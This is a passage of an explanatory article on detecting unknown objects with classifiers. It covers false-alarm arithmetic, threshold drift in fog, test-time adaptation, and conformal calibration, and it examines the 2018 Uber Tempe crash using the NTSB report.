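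The unknown cases a lung clinic is most likely to see are among the hardest to detect. On 115 scans of rare lung cancers, such as small-cell carcinoma, ZIO had an AUROC of 87.0%, compared with 79.7% for Mahalanobis distance. On benign lung conditions, ZIO's AUROC was over 97%. The known and unknown scans in this test came from different collections, so differences in how laboratories prepared the tissue may have made detection easier than it would be in a single hospital.

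### Why most alarms are false

Unknown objects are rare on most roads, which affects the value of an alarm more than the detector's quality does. Suppose a system classifies 100,000 objects, 100 of them unknown, and its threshold accepts 95% of known objects. It then rejects the other 5% of the 99,900 known objects, producing 4,995 false alarms.

| FPR@95 | Unknowns caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
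|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35 | 4,995 | 0.7% |
| 17% | 83 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 0% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

The first two rows match the best results of the strong ImageNet classifier EVA02-L on Fi-ImageNet-1k and NINCO. The last row describes a detector that never misses an unknown, but 98% of its alarms are still false.

Only a more lenient threshold raises the share of real alarms much, and it lets more unknowns through. On the industrial sorting images, the best detector accepted 35.7% of near unknowns at the 95% threshold and 54.6% at the 99% threshold. With the same 100,000 objects, moving to the 99% threshold would cut false alarms from 4,995 to 999, but it would also cut the number of unknowns caught from 64 to 45. The share of real alarms would rise from 1.3% to 4.3%. For half of the alarms to be real while the system still catches 83 unknowns, it could reject only 83 known objects, which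 means accepting 99.92% of all known objects.

A camera sees each object many times, so the system could raise an alarm only when it rejects an object in three frames in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, false alarms would fall to about 12, and a detector with an FPR@95 of 17% would still catch 57 unknowns. More than 80% of alarms would be real. But the errors are far from independent, because a pedestrian in an unusual coat is wearing the same coat in the next frame. Waiting for three frames also takes time that the vehicle may need for braking.

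A detector's alarms can be right more often in a hospital than on a motorway. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a cancer outside the known classes. A threshold that accepts 95% of known-class scans causes about 48 false alarms, and ZIO, with its 18.9% miss rate for pancreatic cancer, catches about 41 of the 50. Nearly half of the alarms are then real, and each false one means a pathologist has to look at a scan again, whereas a false alarm on a motorway might cause a rear-end collision.

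### How fog moves the threshold

These calculations assume that the threshold still accepts 95% of known objects once the system is in use. Suppose the scores of known and unknown objects each follow a bell curve, with averages of 10 and 5 respectively and a standard deviation of 2. The engineer sets the threshold at 6.7 in clear weather.

| Conditions | Known objects rejected | Unknowns accepted | AUROC |
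|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 5% | 20% | 96% |
| Fog lowers every score by 2 | 26% | 3% | 96% |
| A new camera raises every score by 2 | 0.4% | 56% | 96% |

In fog, the system would raise about 26,000 false alarms per 100,000 objects. With the new camera, it would raise few false alarms but miss more than half of the unknown objects. AUROC stays the same throughout because it depends only on the order of the scores, so a good AUROC in every kind of weather doesn't mean that the same threshold works in each.

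Changes in conditions also bring the scores of known and unknown classes closer together. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy...* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) tested a network on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of severe artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog. The network's accuracy on known classes fell from 93.9% on clean images to 81.7% on damaged ones. At the 95% threshold, it also accepted 79.5% of the unknowns, which were damaged pictures of house numbers.

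One popular remedy is test-time adaptation, in which the network keeps adjusting some of its weights to incoming images, without labels. Tent, the simplest method in the comparison, adjusts the weights to make the network more confident in its answers. SoTTA does the same but learns only from images on which the network is already confident. UniEnt first estimates which images show unknown classes, then makes the network less confident on those and more confident on the rest.

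| Method | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 77.9% | 79.5% |
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.0% | 82.7% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 68.1% | 88.8% |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 87.2% | 61.3% |

Tent and SoTTA made the network better at classifying known objects but worse at rejecting new ones, a loss that a team tracking only accuracy would have missed. The size of this loss depends on the unknown classes. With CIFAR-100 classes in place of house numbers, Tent lowered AUROC by less than a point.

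These results apply only loosely to road driving. Half of the images in each batch were unknown, while unknowns are rare in road-camera images, so adaptation might do less harm there. The detection scores also came from the network's output probabilities. A feature-based detector has a further problem because Tent changes the network's normalisation layers, which shifts the features away from the class averages or boxes that the detector stored.

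Li and Shelhamer also chose their thresholds on damaged images, so their results measure how well the scores separate known from unknown images. A threshold chosen in clear weather could do worse. With Tent, even at the threshold with the best balance, rejection lowered the share of known images that the network accepted and correctly named from 85% to 70%, and the network rejected 60% of unknown images.

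Engineers can at least notice a shift without any labels. Because unknowns are so rare, the system should reject close to 5% of all objects. Among 1,000 separate objects, that is about 50, give or take 14. If it rejects 260, as in the fog example, or 4, as with the new camera, the threshold almost certainly no longer rejects 5% of known objects. The team can then collect known objects in the new conditions and recalibrate.

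### What calibration can guarantee

Conformal calibration turns the promise to accept 95% of known objects into a mathematical guarantee. It works with any detection score, good or bad. To reject at most 5% of known objects:

1. Collect 999 known images that neither the classifier nor the detector used in training.
2. Sort their detection scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the 50th lowest score, and reject any new object that scores below it.

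If the new object is known and comes from the same source as the 999 images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. The system rejects the object only if its score is among the lowest 50, which has a 50/1,000, or 5%, chance of happening. With n images and a limit of α, the threshold is the score whose place in the order is α(n + 1) rounded down.

The 5% rejection rate is an average over possible sets of calibration images and over known objects. For one set of 999 images, the true rate will usually lie between about 3.7% and 6.4%. The rate for a single class, such as pedestrians, can exceed 5% even when the overall rate does not. Engineers can calibrate separately for each predicted class, which would limit rejections among the known objects that the classifier labels "pedestrian". But the detector would still apply the car threshold to a pedestrian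 that the classifier labels "car".

The procedure uses no unknown objects, so it can't limit how many of them the system misses. The 999 calibration scores are the same whether the deer on a certain road all score below the threshold and are caught, or all score above it and are missed. A detector that ignores the picture and rejects 5% of objects at random has the same guarantee, and it misses 95% of unknowns.

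A guarantee about missed unknowns requires an assumption about where future unknowns will come from. If they come from the same source as 999 unknown images an engineer already has, applying the same steps in reverse gives a threshold that accepts at most 5% of unknowns. That assumption might be justified in a factory where the same kinds of debris always appear on the belt. It would be hard to defend on a public road, where the next unknown may be something nobody has photographed.

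The guarantee for known objects also assumes that new objects come from the same source as the calibration images. Fog violates this assumption, and so does a calibration set of 999 consecutive video frames, which might contain only 20 different cars.

### How a vehicle handled an "unknown" object

An accurate alarm is useful only if the rest of the system responds sensibly. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records how the driving software labelled her.

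| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the vehicle's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the vehicle's path |

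The software had three known classes (vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists) and labelled unknown objects "other". In the crash, it failed to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual situation. Because pedestrians were a known class, the crash is not an example of a classifier failing on an unseen one. According to the NTSB, the software's design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

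The crash shows what can happen after a system labels an object "unknown". The software treated any "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the vehicle's path. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking towards the vehicle's lane. A more sensitive detector of unseen classes could have made this worse, because every extra switch to "other" would have erased those positions again.

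The vehicle had room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres away and travelling at about 20 metres per second. Its software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and increased it gradually, so the vehicle needed roughly 42 metres to stop. The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop in time.

It then did nothing for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the human operator was supposed to take over. The crash shows how dangerous such a delay can be, even though the alarm arithmetic explains why a developer might want one.

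The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It also listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors. The report includes no test of a feature-based detector, so it gives no evidence that one would have saved the woman's life.

### Fallback actions and independent sensors

After rejecting an object, a system can hand control to a person, slow down, stop, or plan a wider path around the object. Handing over control is the easiest option to build, but the Tempe crash showed its weakness. The operator had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone. The software's warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an attentive driver to stop.

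When an alarm is usually false, slowing slightly is a better response than braking hard. Braking hard for each of 4,995 harmless objects will eventually cause a crash, while easing off for them only annoys the passengers. The planner should also allow for an unknown object to move. If the object is 3 metres from the vehicle's lane and might be a person walking at 1.4 metres per second, it could be in the lane in about 2 seconds.

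After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed and to brake hard in an emergency without the one-second delay. Uber reported no increase in false emergency braking, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash. In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and avoided her. Because Uber changed several things at once, the simulation doesn't show how much each change helped.

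Lidar and radar can detect that something is on the road without knowing what it is. They measure distance with laser light and radio waves, so they work in the dark. In the Tempe crash, radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar detected her 5.2 seconds before. She became visible in the forward camera recordings about 2 seconds before impact. However, investigators who visited at night found the street much brighter than it appears in the video.

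The extra sensors did not save her because they all fed the same software, which chose one label and predicted a path from it. A sensor is an independent check only if it can trigger the brakes without relying on that software. A simple rule could slow the vehicle whenever lidar detects a solid object near its path, whatever label the classifier assigns. This rule may slow the vehicle for a drifting plastic bag and miss a brick. If a lidar's beams are 0.4 degrees apart, the gap between them is 70 centimetres at 100 metres, which is wide enough for a brick to go undetected.

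Volvo had installed a second braking system in the test vehicle at the factory. Uber's software switched it off whenever the software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and there was no way to prioritize conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

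After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and the two companies agreed which system would take priority. Volvo's system is an independent check on Uber's classifier, but it is also limited to a list of object types (vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals), which doesn't include, for example, a mattress.

Safety standards cover unknown objects as part of a broader class of hazards. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design can't handle the situation. Developers who follow it are expected to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for vehicle systems that use AI. In the United States, the government's 2017 guidance on automated driving covered object detection and a safe fallback, but the NTSB pointed out that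 it was voluntary and gave developers no way to check whether their safety processes were adequate.

Software can fail to account for a hazard even when people in the company know about it. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and their training covered such situations.
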